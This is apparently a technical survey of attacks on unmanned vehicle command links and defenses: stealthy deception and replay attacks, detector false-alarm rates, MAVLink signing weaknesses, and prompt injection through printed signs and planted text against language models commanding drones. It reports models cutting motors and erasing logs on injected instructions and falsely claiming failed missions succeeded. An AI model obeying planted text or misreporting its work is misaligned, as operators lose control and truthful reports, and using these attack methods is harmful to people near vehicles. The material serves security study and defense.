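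Weerakkody and colleagues report that, under certain control methods, the test's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate tends to zero as the replay continues. The total variation distance limits this same difference in the waypoint example. The recorded values came from normal operation, so once the test has settled, it raises alarms about as often as it would without an attack.

A replay suits a centrifuge better than a moving vehicle, because old position reports from a robot on patrol would show it in the wrong place. Old reports from a parked sentry robot or a hovering drone would be more convincing, because its reports change little from minute to minute.

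### Subtracting the effect of the attack

An attacker who knows how the vehicle responds to orders can hide changes to its course while it moves. Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, showed how to do this perfectly for a linear system, one in which the combined effect of two inputs is the sum of their separate effects. Let u be the operator's order, a the attacker's addition, and P the rule that turns inputs into motion. The vehicle's true motion y is then:

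y = P(u + a) = Pu + Pa

The attacker calculates Pa, the part of the motion that the attack caused, and subtracts it from the vehicle's report. The operator receives:

y − Pa = Pu

An attacker who changes a command can also change the robot's report, so that the operator receives exactly what they would have received without the attack. For example, if the operator orders the robot to drive at 2 meters per second for 10 seconds and the attacker adds 1 meter per second, the robot travels 30 meters. The attacker then subtracts 10 meters from the reported distance, and the operator receives the expected 20.

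The method also preserves real-world effects in the telemetry. If a slope carries the robot another half meter, it travels 30.5 meters and the telemetry shows 20.5, as it would have without the attack. Telemetry from a simulation would lack that half meter. Smith points out that even perfect knowledge of the noise statistics would therefore not help the defender.

Smith tested the method in a simulation of two irrigation canals, with a controller that adjusted the gates over a network. After 50 minutes, the attacker lowered the first canal's water level by 0.1 meters. When the operator later ordered a rise from 0.64 to 0.94 meters, the true level rose only to 0.84 meters, but the reports showed 0.94. The largest visible sign of the attack was a deviation of 0.03 meters in the second canal's reported level, which lasted about 10 minutes after the attack began. Smith expected noise and small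 changes in flow to hide this deviation, although the simulation included no sensor noise.

The attacker must be able to change both the orders and the reports, and needs a model of how the system responds. The attacker does not need to know the operator's control software. According to Smith, the model can be imperfect as long as its error is smaller than the variation the controller's designers allowed for.

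### What can expose the attacker

An error in the attacker's model of the robot leaves a trace proportional to the size of the attack. If the operator commands u, the attacker adds a, and the attacker's model is Q instead of the true response P, the operator receives Pu + (P − Q)a instead of Pu. Suppose the operator orders 20 meters and the attacker adds 10, but mud makes the robot cover only 90% of the ordered distance. The robot travels 27 meters instead of 30. The attacker's model does not include mud, so the attacker subtracts the full 10 meters and reports 17. Without the attack, the report would have shown 18. To use the missing meter as evidence, the operator would have to know how much the mud should have slowed the robot.

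Vehicles are harder to model than canals because their dynamics are not linear. The effect of a steering change depends on the robot's speed and heading, and tracks slip. An attacker can read speed and heading from the telemetry, but errors in the model tend to build up over a long drive. A small diversion late in the journey is therefore easier to hide than a large one that starts early.

**An independent sensor** helps because the attacker has to falsify its readings too. It could be a camera on another vehicle, as long as its pictures do not travel over the compromised link. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) combines sensors that the attacker cannot reach with small extra control inputs. The method calculates the range of readings that normal noise could produce and the range that each possible attack could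 produce, then chooses inputs that push these ranges apart. Once they no longer overlap, detection is guaranteed. The method worked in a simulation of a drone with falsified satellite and lidar readings, but it requires some sensors that are known to be safe.

Mo and Sinopoli proposed a hidden test signal, or physical watermark, as a defense against replay. The controller adds small random changes to its orders and looks for their effect in the reports. For instance, a ground station could make a robot weave by a few centimeters in a random pattern. Recorded telemetry would show an old pattern instead of the current one. Weerakkody and colleagues describe a detector that simulates the expected response and measures how closely the reports match it, since replayed reports do not.

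The random changes make control less precise, and larger ones are easier to detect but do more harm. In a simulation of four connected water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues accepted control that was 30% worse on a standard measure to make a replay detectable, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%.

This defense works only if the attacker cannot read the signal. A man-in-the-middle attacker on an unencrypted command link can read every order, including the random changes, and simulate a vehicle that responds to them. A unit could encrypt its orders to hide the signal, but both ends would then need a key, which they could also use to authenticate the orders directly.

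Smith's attack defeats the test signal even if the attacker never reads it. If the operator adds a hidden test signal h to the order u, and the attacker adds a, the vehicle's motion is P(u + h + a). The attacker subtracts Pa from the reported motion, so the operator receives P(u + h), which includes the expected response to the test signal.

| False reports | What the attacker needs | Would a hidden test signal expose them? |
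|---|---|---|
| A recording of earlier reports | A period of steady operation to record | Yes |
| A simulation of the vehicle obeying the operator | A model of the vehicle and the operator's orders | Only if the attacker cannot read the signal |
| Real reports with the attack's effect subtracted | A model of the vehicle and the ability to change orders and reports | No, if the model is accurate |

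To catch attackers who know the model, Weerakkody and colleagues propose adding components whose behavior changes at random, with their own sensors. The defender can calculate the changes from a secret number, but an attacker without that number cannot work out what the extra sensors should report. In their simulation, an attacker who knew every change stayed hidden, while one who knew only the statistics of the changes was easy to detect. The secret number serves as a key, but the method requires extra hardware on every vehicle.

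Physical checks can still help where cryptography cannot. Weerakkody and colleagues give the example of someone heating a temperature sensor, which then sends a false reading with a valid authentication code. Navigation spoofing has the same effect on a robot that signs its position reports, since the signature shows only that the report came from the robot.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector that catches every attack can be nearly useless if attacks are rare. The GVR-BOT detector, in its fastest version with a vote, has a false-positive rate of 1.6%. At that rate, a detector making ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, would produce 576 false alarms in an hour without attacks.

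Now suppose that one decision in 10,000 concerns an attack. In an average hour, 3.6 decisions do, and the detector catches them all. It also flags about 576 of the other 35,996. The share of alarms that are right is:

3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 576) = 0.6%

An operator who investigated every alarm would therefore find nothing wrong more than 99 times out of 100. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall 160-fold, to about 0.01%.

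The 576 false alarms may represent far fewer separate incidents. If they were spread evenly, one would come about every six seconds, but if they all fell within a single minute, the operator would have one false incident an hour. Real attacks also come in runs. At the same overall rate, attacks lasting a minute each would occur about once in 167 hours, and the operator would deal with some 160 false incidents in that time. About 0.6% of alarms would again be correct.

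Requiring several alarms in a row is less effective when false alarms cluster. The GVR-BOT detector's false alarm rate was 3.6% on single images and 1.6% when three alarms in a row were required. If the errors had been independent, three in a row would have occurred only about 0.005% of the time. They must therefore have come in runs, as they might if one stretch of rough ground affected many images.

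The one-in-10,000 figure is only an illustration. A vehicle under heavy electronic attack would receive false orders far more often, so its alarms would be more likely to be correct. On a routine supply run, false orders might be much rarer than one in 10,000. The same detector can therefore be useful on one mission and a nuisance on the next, and operators cannot tell which it will be from its published accuracy.

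Tufekci and Tunc designed their system to discard a suspicious order and send the drone a safe one, such as an order to return to its launch point or land. With frequent false alarms, the drone would seldom finish a mission. An enemy could also end a mission by sending crude forgeries for the system to detect. Asking the operator to confirm a suspicious order would disrupt the mission less, but a man-in-the-middle attacker could intercept the question and answer it.

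### Detectors tested in 2025 and 2026

Tufekci and Tunc's detector is one of the more complete recent designs because it runs on a real drone and checks both orders and sensor readings. It uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. It bases each decision on 20 consecutive MAVLink messages, using details such as their length, sender number and contents. It also tracks the stage of the flight, so it treats an order to land during takeoff, for example, as unusual.

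Tufekci and Tunc recorded normal flights and four kinds of attack: navigation spoofing, man-in-the-middle, replay and flooding. They flew each scenario ten times, for about two hours in total. The detector labeled 98.08% of the test data correctly, with an estimated delay of about a quarter of a second. It used three and a half of the four processor cores on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, but only one core on a computer with a graphics processor.

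The man-in-the-middle attack sent the drone wrong coordinates and waypoints mid-flight. In the normal flights, the drone followed a planned path without interference. A new waypoint may therefore have been enough to mark a flight as an attack, but real operators change waypoints too.

Tufekci and Tunc give no false-positive rate and no separate results for each attack, but they do report a precision of 0.9620 and an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, of 0.9713. Those figures and the accuracy match exactly what the detector would score if 42 of every 52 test samples were of one kind, presumably normal flight, and the other 10 were attacks. It would have labeled 9 of those attacks correctly, and the remaining 1 would be of a type that it always labeled as normal. A poorly trained version of the detector scored 80.77%, or 42 out of 52, which is what it would score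 by labeling every sample as normal.

If this reconstruction is right, the detector raised no false alarms in the test but missed every example of one kind of attack. The reconstruction is inferred from rounded scores, and Tufekci and Tunc do not report such a failure. A table of results for each kind of attack would show whether it happened.

Tufekci and Tunc rejected another version, which scored 100% on the test data, because they expected it to fail on new data. They were probably right to be wary, but if a perfect score on their test is such weak evidence of how a model will perform on new data, a score of 98% may be weak evidence too.

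The paper did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. It discusses attackers who change the timing of replays, mix false orders with genuine ones or alter settings slowly, and argues that these attacks remain detectable when they cause inconsistencies over time. An attacker who copied the operator's behavior well would avoid such inconsistencies.

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) tested an attacker who adapts, using a simulated electric car. The attacker had no model of the car, only recorded traffic from two maneuvers, and used it to learn how to calculate the value that a residual test compares with its threshold. The attack took place during a lane change, which was in neither the attacker's recordings nor the training data of five learned detectors. The detectors were set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, and an attack counted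 as stealthy if they raised alarms no more than 3% of the time.

The attack pushed the car up to 1.27 meters off course, more than the 0.9 meters the study treats as hazardous. An attacker with a full model of the car achieved 1.25 meters. Keeping a vehicle's design secret may therefore offer little protection if an enemy can record its traffic, although a car on a simulated road is easier to predict than a tracked robot in mud.

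## Language models in command of vehicles

Most of the attacks described so far depend on a false message or a false sensor signal. If a language model commands the vehicle, an attacker may also be able to redirect it by prompt injection, for example with ordinary words on a printed sign. Authenticating the command link would not protect against this, because the words on the sign are not sent over the link.

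### From a request to a function call

A language model produces text, so other software has to turn its output into movement. Developers usually give the model a list of functions, such as "take off", "fly to this point" and "land", with a description of each. The operator types or speaks a request, and the model outputs the name of a function and its inputs, such as a height of 20 meters. A program on the ground runs the function, sends the matching command to the vehicle, and adds the result to the conversation. The model uses that result to choose the next function, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs a message that the mission is finished.

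Ramos Silva and Burke built and tested DroneServer, a system that connects language models to drones through MAVLink (*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, 2026). It gives the model 98 functions, whose descriptions alone take up about 23,000 tokens (word fragments) in every request. The model's only record of the flight is the text of the conversation, and its only information about the drone's position comes from the server.

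The autopilot still keeps the drone stable, making hundreds of corrections a second. Language models are far slower, with median times of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per step. A ground robot moving at 5 meters per second would cover 3 to 15 meters in that time, so a language model can choose the robot's destination but cannot be responsible for braking when someone steps in front of it.

In return, the operator can ask for things that nobody programmed. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Kumar, 2025) describes a drone and a ground robot that carried out seven missions given in plain language, some over distances of about a kilometer. A language-model planner used maps that the two machines built on the way and shared when they had contact, and it could handle changes to the task during the mission. In one DroneServer mission, the model had to look up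 the nearest hospital through a map service, fly there and return, and it succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. Ramos Silva and Burke found that a plain script worked better for fixed tasks. Their script passed all eight missions it flew on ArduPilot, faster than the models and with exact timing.

### One stream of text

MAVLink gives every message a type number, and the autopilot handles orders and reports with different code, so a position report cannot act as a landing order, whatever it contains. A language model instead receives the operator's request, the function descriptions, the vehicle's reports and the camera images as one sequence, and computes its next output from all of it. Developers mark which parts came from the operator and train models to give those parts priority. But this priority is a learned tendency that no separate code enforces, so the model cannot reliably tell who wrote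 a given sentence.

Suppose an operator tells a robot to follow a road to a depot. On the way, its camera picks up a sign saying that the road is mined and all vehicles must turn left. Either friendly engineers or the enemy may have put it up. The model has to read signs like this to be of much use, but nothing in the picture proves who wrote it.

An attacker on the network could add the same sentence to one of the robot's reports to the model, or could change the model's order on its way to the robot. Signing messages in both directions prevents both attacks, as long as the attacker has no key. Signing does not protect against the board, because the robot signs its camera image, which is a true picture of what stands beside the road. If the model then orders a left turn, the ground station signs that order too, and the robot goes where the attacker wants even though every signature is valid.

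Planted text can also reach the model through other sources it consults. DroneServer labels text from outside services, such as the map service, as data. Ramos Silva and Burke write that this reduces the risk of injection through these services but does not prevent it.

### Signs that redirected vehicles

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs to mislead models that interpret camera images for drones and cars. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public. They assumed an attacker who can show the camera a sign but has no access to the vehicle or its software. The attacker can try out signs on the same model beforehand and knows the developer's standing instructions to the model.

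The researchers designed each sign in two stages. A second language model proposed short phrases, received the results, and proposed more. A search program then tried the phrases in different colors and concentrated on the combinations that worked best. Because an attacker cannot know exactly what the camera will capture, the program looked for a single sign that worked across many images of a scene.

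The researchers tested the signs in three tasks. A drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the sign was on the crowded roof. A car waited while pedestrians crossed, and the sign carried an instruction to move. A drone searched for a particular police car, and the sign made a different car look like the right one. The researchers also tried printed signs with a small robotic vehicle. Another robot blocked its path, so the correct decision was to stop.

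The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted when tested on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
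| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the wrong answer even with no sign present, so the effect of the sign itself was smaller than the figures in the last column, at about 18 percentage points in the driving task. The figures for the robotic vehicle measure decisions on photographs from its camera, taken in varying positions and light, and do not count collisions.

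GPT-4o's explanations show that it had detected the danger. In one, it wrote that the robotic vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, then concluded from the sign that moving forward was safe. Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a simulator, where the drone's view changed continuously. The drone chose the safe roof in every run without a sign, but landed on the dangerous roof in 92% of runs with one.

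A hastily written sign would probably do worse. In the landing task, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer only 6.3% of the time when the wording was poor, even with the best colors. Good wording raised this to 25.5% in plain colors and 72.8% in well-chosen colors. The attack was easier in the police-car task, where good wording in plain colors succeeded 86.5% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also changed the car's decision, so a bystander might be unable to read a sign that affects the car.

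In two of these tasks, the signs gave the model false information rather than an order. The sign on the roof marked it as safe to land on, and the sign on the car labeled it falsely. Such signs could deceive even a model that reliably refused orders from anyone but its operator, because they supply false evidence for a decision that the operator asked it to make. In this respect they resemble navigation spoofing more than a forged command.

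Burbano and colleagues argue that requiring authentication for outside instructions works only where the trusted people are a closed group, such as a household with a smart speaker. It fails on a public street, where a car should respond to a road worker it has never seen before. A military vehicle's situation is closer to the household's, since its unit can list who may give it orders. But the vehicle still has to read what others have written, such as minefield warnings and bridge weight limits.

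GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B are well behind the models of late 2026, so the percentages do not show how current models would perform. The researchers gave the models no extra training for the task. They also did not test a military vehicle, and an enemy may not have access to the model such a vehicle uses. An enemy could practice on a similar public model, but the study reports a separate search for each of its two models and does not establish how well a sign made for one would work on the other.

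### How well the models flew

Ramos Silva and Burke's more recent study, DroneServer, covered eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in its main tests. This counts xAI's Grok 4.20 twice, because it flew with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Each model flew eight missions, five times each, with simulated versions of both ArduPilot and PX4. The researchers scored 1,037 trials in all, 1,010 in simulation and 27 with real drones, including trials of further models and two extra missions. They judged each trial from flight records that the model could not alter.

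Eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of the six routine missions on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. These figures ignore how long the drone hovered in the first mission, which asked for about ten seconds. The drone came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. If the hovering time counts, one model reaches 90% on ArduPilot and three do on PX4. A language model has no clock and can let time pass only by calling another function, so the length of the hover depended on how many calls the model made and how long each took.

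Even the lower figures may slightly overstate the models' performance. After fixing faults in their server, the researchers flew some failed trials again but did not replace any that had passed. Results vary from flight to flight, so repeating only the failed trials raises the pass rate even if the fix changes nothing. When the researchers repeated 17 PX4 trials that had passed, 3 failed.

Of the 27 scored flights with real quadcopters, 25 passed. The quadcopters flew inside netted cages, no higher than 3 meters and no faster than 2 meters per second, while a safety pilot held a switch that could cut the motors. The flights show that the system works on real hardware, but they give little evidence of how it would perform in the open.

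### Failures reported as successes

Of the 1,037 trials, 124 failed, and in 62 of those the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. Ramos Silva and Burke read all 62 transcripts. In 5, the server had wrongly reported to the model that the mission was complete. In 23, the server had sent a true but easily misread message, most often "success" when the drone had accepted an order to move but had not yet moved. In the other 34, nothing from the server supported the claim. One model reported its mission complete alongside a position that put the drone 1,209 meters from its launch point.

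Success reports were still usually right, because most flights passed. The model falsely reported success in 62 trials. If it also reported success in all 913 trials that passed, 6% of its 975 success reports were false. The share is higher if some of the 913 ended without a claim of success, as they probably did where the right response was to refuse.

The operator can therefore receive a false account of a flight even when no attacker is on the link. An operator who reads the model's summaries instead of the telemetry might also miss a hijacking that the telemetry would have revealed.

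### A geofence and a confirmation code

Ramos Silva and Burke designed DroneServer on the assumption that the model commanding the drone cannot be trusted. The server checks every function call before sending anything to the drone. Two of these checks had very different results.

The first is a geofence. In 110 trials, the model's mission was to fly to a point 50 kilometers away, well outside the permitted zone. The model declined in 48. In the other 62 it issued the command, and the server rejected it every time, so no drone left the zone. In 30 trials of the same mission on an older open-source server that has no geofence, the drone left the zone 9 times.

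The 62 refusals all came from one mission with one distant target, so the evidence is less varied than it may appear. During testing, the researchers also found and fixed a fault in the server's height check that could have hidden a breach of the geofence. A more important limit for a command link is that the geofence covers only commands that pass through the server, so an attacker who sends MAVLink orders straight to the drone bypasses it. The geofence also relies on correct telemetry, which an attacker can falsify.

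The second check is for dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors or erasing the flight logs. When the model first requests one, the server sends back a warning about the consequences, a request for confirmation, and a random code. The server carries out the command only if the same client repeats it with that code within a short time.

To test this, the researchers planted text in the model's input that told it to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 meters and erase the logs. The text included an invented authorization code. The server rejected every invented code and refused the climb. But Grok 4.20 with reasoning off requested the motor cut, received the genuine code, sent it back, and cut the motors in all ten of its trials, though the drone was on the ground with its motors already off. It erased the logs the same way in six of those trials. Two models outside the main group also returned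 the code and cut the simulated drone's motors, in one trial each. One had 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size) and the other had 4 billion.

The confirmation adds little because the question goes back to the model that the planted text has already deceived. Let p be the chance that a model follows the planted text far enough to request the command, and q the chance that it then confirms:

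chance that the command runs = p × q

If the model requested the planted command 10% of the time (p) and a separate, undeceived judge approved one such request in ten (q), the command would run 1% of the time. But the model is asked to confirm its own request while the planted text is still in the conversation, so its confirmation is not an independent check. Grok confirmed in all ten trials, so q was close to 1, and if q is 1, the command still runs 10% of the time. The server's message included an instruction not to confirm requests that came from text the model was reading, but this did not help.

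The code proves that the confirmation comes from the client that received the question, but not that the operator wanted the command. It is useful against accidents because it stops an invented code, a replayed one, or a single mistaken call. To stop a deceived model, Ramos Silva and Burke propose a second step that the model can neither read nor write, such as a button for the operator, but they have not built one.

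### Which armed forces are testing this

The United States has the best-documented program. In January 2026 it offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into orders for a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One (2026) reported that the contest is meant to let commanders direct groups of drones from different makers, on land, at sea or in the air.

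The announcement does not mention language models, but companies that make them took part. OpenAI joined two defense companies that the Pentagon had selected, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). People familiar with the matter said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or choose targets. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were also competing, and its *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had submitted a proposal.

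According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the whole project, not only on voice control. The six-month contest was to have five phases, from software development to real-world tests, with later phases covering finding targets and eventually attacking them. xAI makes Grok 4.20, but the public reports do not specify which model or settings its entry uses.

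On November 19, 2026, ten months after the launch, the department announced that the program had advanced and that it would publish the results once the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement includes no figures on errors or on resistance to attack, so the contest's progress is hard to judge from outside.

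Defense officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited to translating commands, The Decoder reported. This limit would protect against planted signs if the model received only the commander's words, but not if it also read the vehicles' reports or images in order to give them new tasks. Scout AI sells a product called Fury for this kind of work. According to the company, Fury reads descriptions of each vehicle's functions and writes instructions for it, much like DroneServer. When one aircraft identifies the target, Fury redirects the others, under a human supervisor. A false label on a car could therefore send several vehicles after the wrong target unless the supervisor noticed.

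The Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle, the P60, in February 2025. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a Reuters investigation, the P60 can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometers per hour and is "powered by DeepSeek", a Chinese AI company. That phrase does not specify whether a language model steers the vehicle, plans its missions or only interprets speech. The investigation relied on research papers, patents and procurement records, and The Jerusalem Post, which also carried it, noted that how widely China has deployed such systems is a state secret. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by a research center at Georgetown University, found evidence that the Chinese military uses Chinese language models, but that evidence covers far more than vehicles.

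A large swarm is not evidence of a language model either. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026). The account credits autonomous algorithms with dividing up the tasks and mentions no language model. Neither country appears to have shown publicly that it uses a language model to command vehicles in regular service, although both are clearly working toward it.

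### Newer models and the failure rate that matters

Some evidence suggests that newer models resist prompt injection better. Nine of the eleven models in DroneServer's main tests carried out no destructive command in any trial. A tenth, GPT-5.2, cut the motors in one trial through an emergency-stop function that did not yet require a code, then refused the rest of the planted instructions. Grok 4.20 refused every time when its reasoning was on. GPT-4o, an older model, gave the attacker's answer for 71% to 93% of the new images in the CHAI tests.

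The comparison exaggerates the progress, though it is unclear by how much. DroneServer's planted text was an open demand for something destructive, which is the easiest kind of injection to recognize, while the CHAI signs carried plausible claims that fitted the task. DroneServer also used one fixed text, whereas Burbano and colleagues searched for the signs that worked best. In the landing task, good wording and colors raised the success rate more than tenfold. A fair test of current models would also let the attacker search for what works best.

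Large models built to reason can still obey false commands. The 235-billion-parameter model that cut the motors was a version built to reason before it answers. Models that read text better may even be more vulnerable. Burbano and colleagues attribute the higher attack success rates against GPT-4o on new images to its superior reading of text. A model that reads distant or badly lit signs more reliably therefore gives an attacker more opportunities, unless it also gets better at judging whether to obey them.

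The number of trials is also small, with each of the main models facing the planted text at most ten times. A model that obeyed the text a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten trials (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056).

How low the rate has to be depends on how often the enemy can try. If a model follows planted text with probability r each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

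1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Failure rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

Printed signs are cheap, and a fleet may pass thousands of them. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would do very well on a test of ordinary length, but an enemy who made 1,000 attempts would more likely than not succeed at least once. Keeping that risk to 1% over 1,000 attempts requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

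Real attempts are not independent. If every vehicle in a fleet runs the same model, a sign that works on one will probably work on many. For a given failure rate, the average number of diverted vehicles stays the same, but many are lost at once, which is worse for a unit that could have coped with losing one at a time.

The acceptable rate also depends on what the model is allowed to order. Taking an unnecessary photograph once in 1,000 attempts would hardly matter, but cutting a motor over a crowded road even once could kill people. Even a model that ignored every planted sign would not protect the vehicle from orders forged on an unsigned command link.

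## Proving who sent a command

A vehicle can authenticate orders using a secret key that an attacker cannot learn by listening to the link. The ground station uses the key to compute a short tag for each order, and the vehicle refuses any order whose tag is wrong. This takes little computing power. Managing the keys is harder, especially when several units share vehicles that an enemy can capture.

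### A tag that depends on a key

Suppose a ground station and a robot hold the same secret key, and the operator orders the robot to grid square 3, 4. The station attaches the time, 10:15:00, and feeds the key, the order and the time into a function that mixes them into a short number, the message authentication code:

tag = F(key, order, time)

The station transmits the order, the time and the tag, but never the key. The robot repeats the calculation on the order and time it received, using its own copy of the key. If the result differs from the tag, the robot discards the order. If they match, the robot checks the time and discards the order if it is too old or no newer than the last one it accepted.

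An attacker who changes the 3 to a 5 now needs the tag for square 5, 4. Unlike a checksum, which anyone can recompute, the tag can't be calculated without the key. If the function is sound, even thousands of recorded orders and tags won't help the attacker find the key. Replaying yesterday's order to advance also fails, because its time is out of date and changing the time would require a new tag.

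### Why encryption alone is not enough

Encryption stops eavesdroppers from reading an order, but not always from changing it. Many ciphers flip some of a message's bits in a pattern that depends on the key. In binary, the 3 in the order above is 0011. Suppose the key produces the pattern 1010, where each 1 means "flip this bit".

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| The operator's number | 0011, which is 3 |
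| Encrypted with the pattern 1010 | 1001 |
| After the attacker flips the two middle bits | 1111 |
| Decrypted with the pattern 1010 | 0101, which is 5 |

The attacker never learned the pattern and only needed to know that the number was a 3 and where it sat in the message, and MAVLink's format is public. Encrypting the checksum does not prevent the attack, because with checksums like MAVLink's, flipping certain message bits always flips the same checksum bits. The attacker can therefore correct the checksum without reading it.

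Allouch and colleagues added four encryption methods to MAVLink in 2019, according to Rebolo and colleagues, and three of them work by flipping bits in this way. One of the three, ChaCha20, hardly reduced the drone's message rate. Tufekci, Tunc and others later tested ciphers that both encrypt a message and compute its tag, using a Raspberry Pi connected to an autopilot. The fastest combined ChaCha20 with a tag. A drone's small computer can therefore handle both encryption and tags, and leaving out the tag saves little.

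### Shared keys and digital signatures

Anyone with the key to check a message authentication code can also use it to make one. If 20 robots share one key with a ground station, an enemy who captures one robot and extracts the key can send valid orders to the other 19.

A digital signature avoids this by using two related keys. The ground station signs with a private key that it never shares, and the robots check the signature with a public key, which cannot create signatures. An enemy who takes a robot apart finds only the public key, but one who captures the ground station can still forge orders.

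Signatures are also better evidence in a dispute over who sent an order. Any holder of a shared key, including the army that owns the drone, could have made the tag on the order. A valid signature points to one private key, although the key's owner can still argue that somebody stole it.

Signatures are larger than tags, so they take longer to send. With the type of key that Rebolo and colleagues use, a signature is 64 bytes and takes about 0.13 seconds to send over a radio that carries 4 kilobits per second. A 16-byte tag takes 0.03 seconds. Designers therefore often use signatures once, to establish who is at each end and agree on a shared key, and then protect each command with a tag.

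### How MAVLink signs a message

The tag that MAVLink 2 calls a signature is a message authentication code. According to MAVLink's documentation, both ends store the same 32-byte key. The sender joins the key, the complete message and a timestamp, then runs them through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any data into 256 bits. The tag is the first 48 bits of the result. Signing adds 13 bytes to the message: one for the link's number, six for the timestamp and six for the tag.

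Cutting the 256-bit result to 48 bits saves space and removes a weakness. An attacker who saw all 256 bits could add data to the end of a message and compute a valid tag for the longer version without the key. The 48 bits don't reveal enough of the result to do this.

A receiver should discard a signed message if the tag is wrong, if the timestamp is older than that of the previous message from the same sender on the same link, or if the timestamp is more than one minute behind the receiver's clock. These rules still let a man-in-the-middle attacker delay a message by up to a minute. Suppose the operator orders a robot to advance and then, seeing danger, to halt. An attacker who blocks both orders can deliver the first one 50 seconds after it was sent. The robot will advance, because the order has a valid tag, nothing newer has arrived, and it is less than a minute old.

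The rules also depend on clocks, but small vehicles often have none or lose the time when the power goes off. MAVLink's documentation therefore recommends saving the time regularly and, after a restart, using the saved time or the system clock, whichever is later. According to PX4's documentation, most people switch a drone off by pulling out its battery, so the saved time usually dates from when somebody last loaded a key. If the drone restarts and cannot get the time from satellites, it could accept an order recorded at any point since that saved time as new, until the operator's first fresh message arrives. This is an inference from the two sets of documentation. An enemy could make such a replay more likely by jamming satellite signals.

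If false satellite signals instead set a vehicle's clock to next month's date when it starts, the vehicle will reject its operator's orders because they will appear more than a minute old. MAVLink partly addresses this with a rule that a device should move its own time forward whenever it receives a correctly signed message with a later time. The ground station would therefore catch up as soon as it received signed telemetry from the vehicle, if its software follows the rule and the attacker does not block the telemetry.

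PX4 accepts some unsigned messages even when signing is on. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), a notice on the site of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes PX4 as rejecting unsigned messages once signing is enabled, but PX4's own documentation lists exceptions for radio status, nearby aircraft and collision warnings, because the equipment that sends them may not support signing. An attacker can therefore report an aircraft that isn't there. If the operator has set the drone to avoid traffic automatically, the false report could change its course without a forged command.

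PX4's documentation differs between versions on how a vehicle gets its first key. In one version, the autopilot accepts keys only over a USB cable. In the other, a vehicle without a key accepts its first one over any link, including radio, and any later change must carry a tag made with the current key. Someone who reached a new vehicle before its owner could therefore load their own key and lock the owner out. The owner could then recover the vehicle only by hand, for instance by deleting the key from its memory card, so PX4 advises loading the first key over a trusted connection. In this second version, the autopilot also refuses to change keys while the vehicle is armed, meaning ready to run its motors. This protects the vehicle in flight, but it also prevents a unit from replacing a stolen key until the drone has landed.

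### Guessing the tag or the key

An attacker without the key can attach random tags to false orders and hope that one is right. A 48-bit tag has 2⁴⁸ possible values, about 281 trillion. If the attacker sends 1,000 orders a second for an hour, the chance that at least one passes is:

3,600,000 ÷ 281,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1.3 in 100 million

At that rate, it would take more than 6,000 years to reach an even chance. A radio that carries 4 kilobits per second could deliver only about 20 orders a second, not 1,000, because the shortest signed MAVLink messages are about 25 bytes long. The chance of success in an hour would then be 50 times smaller. The flood of messages would also be very noticeable and might block the link.

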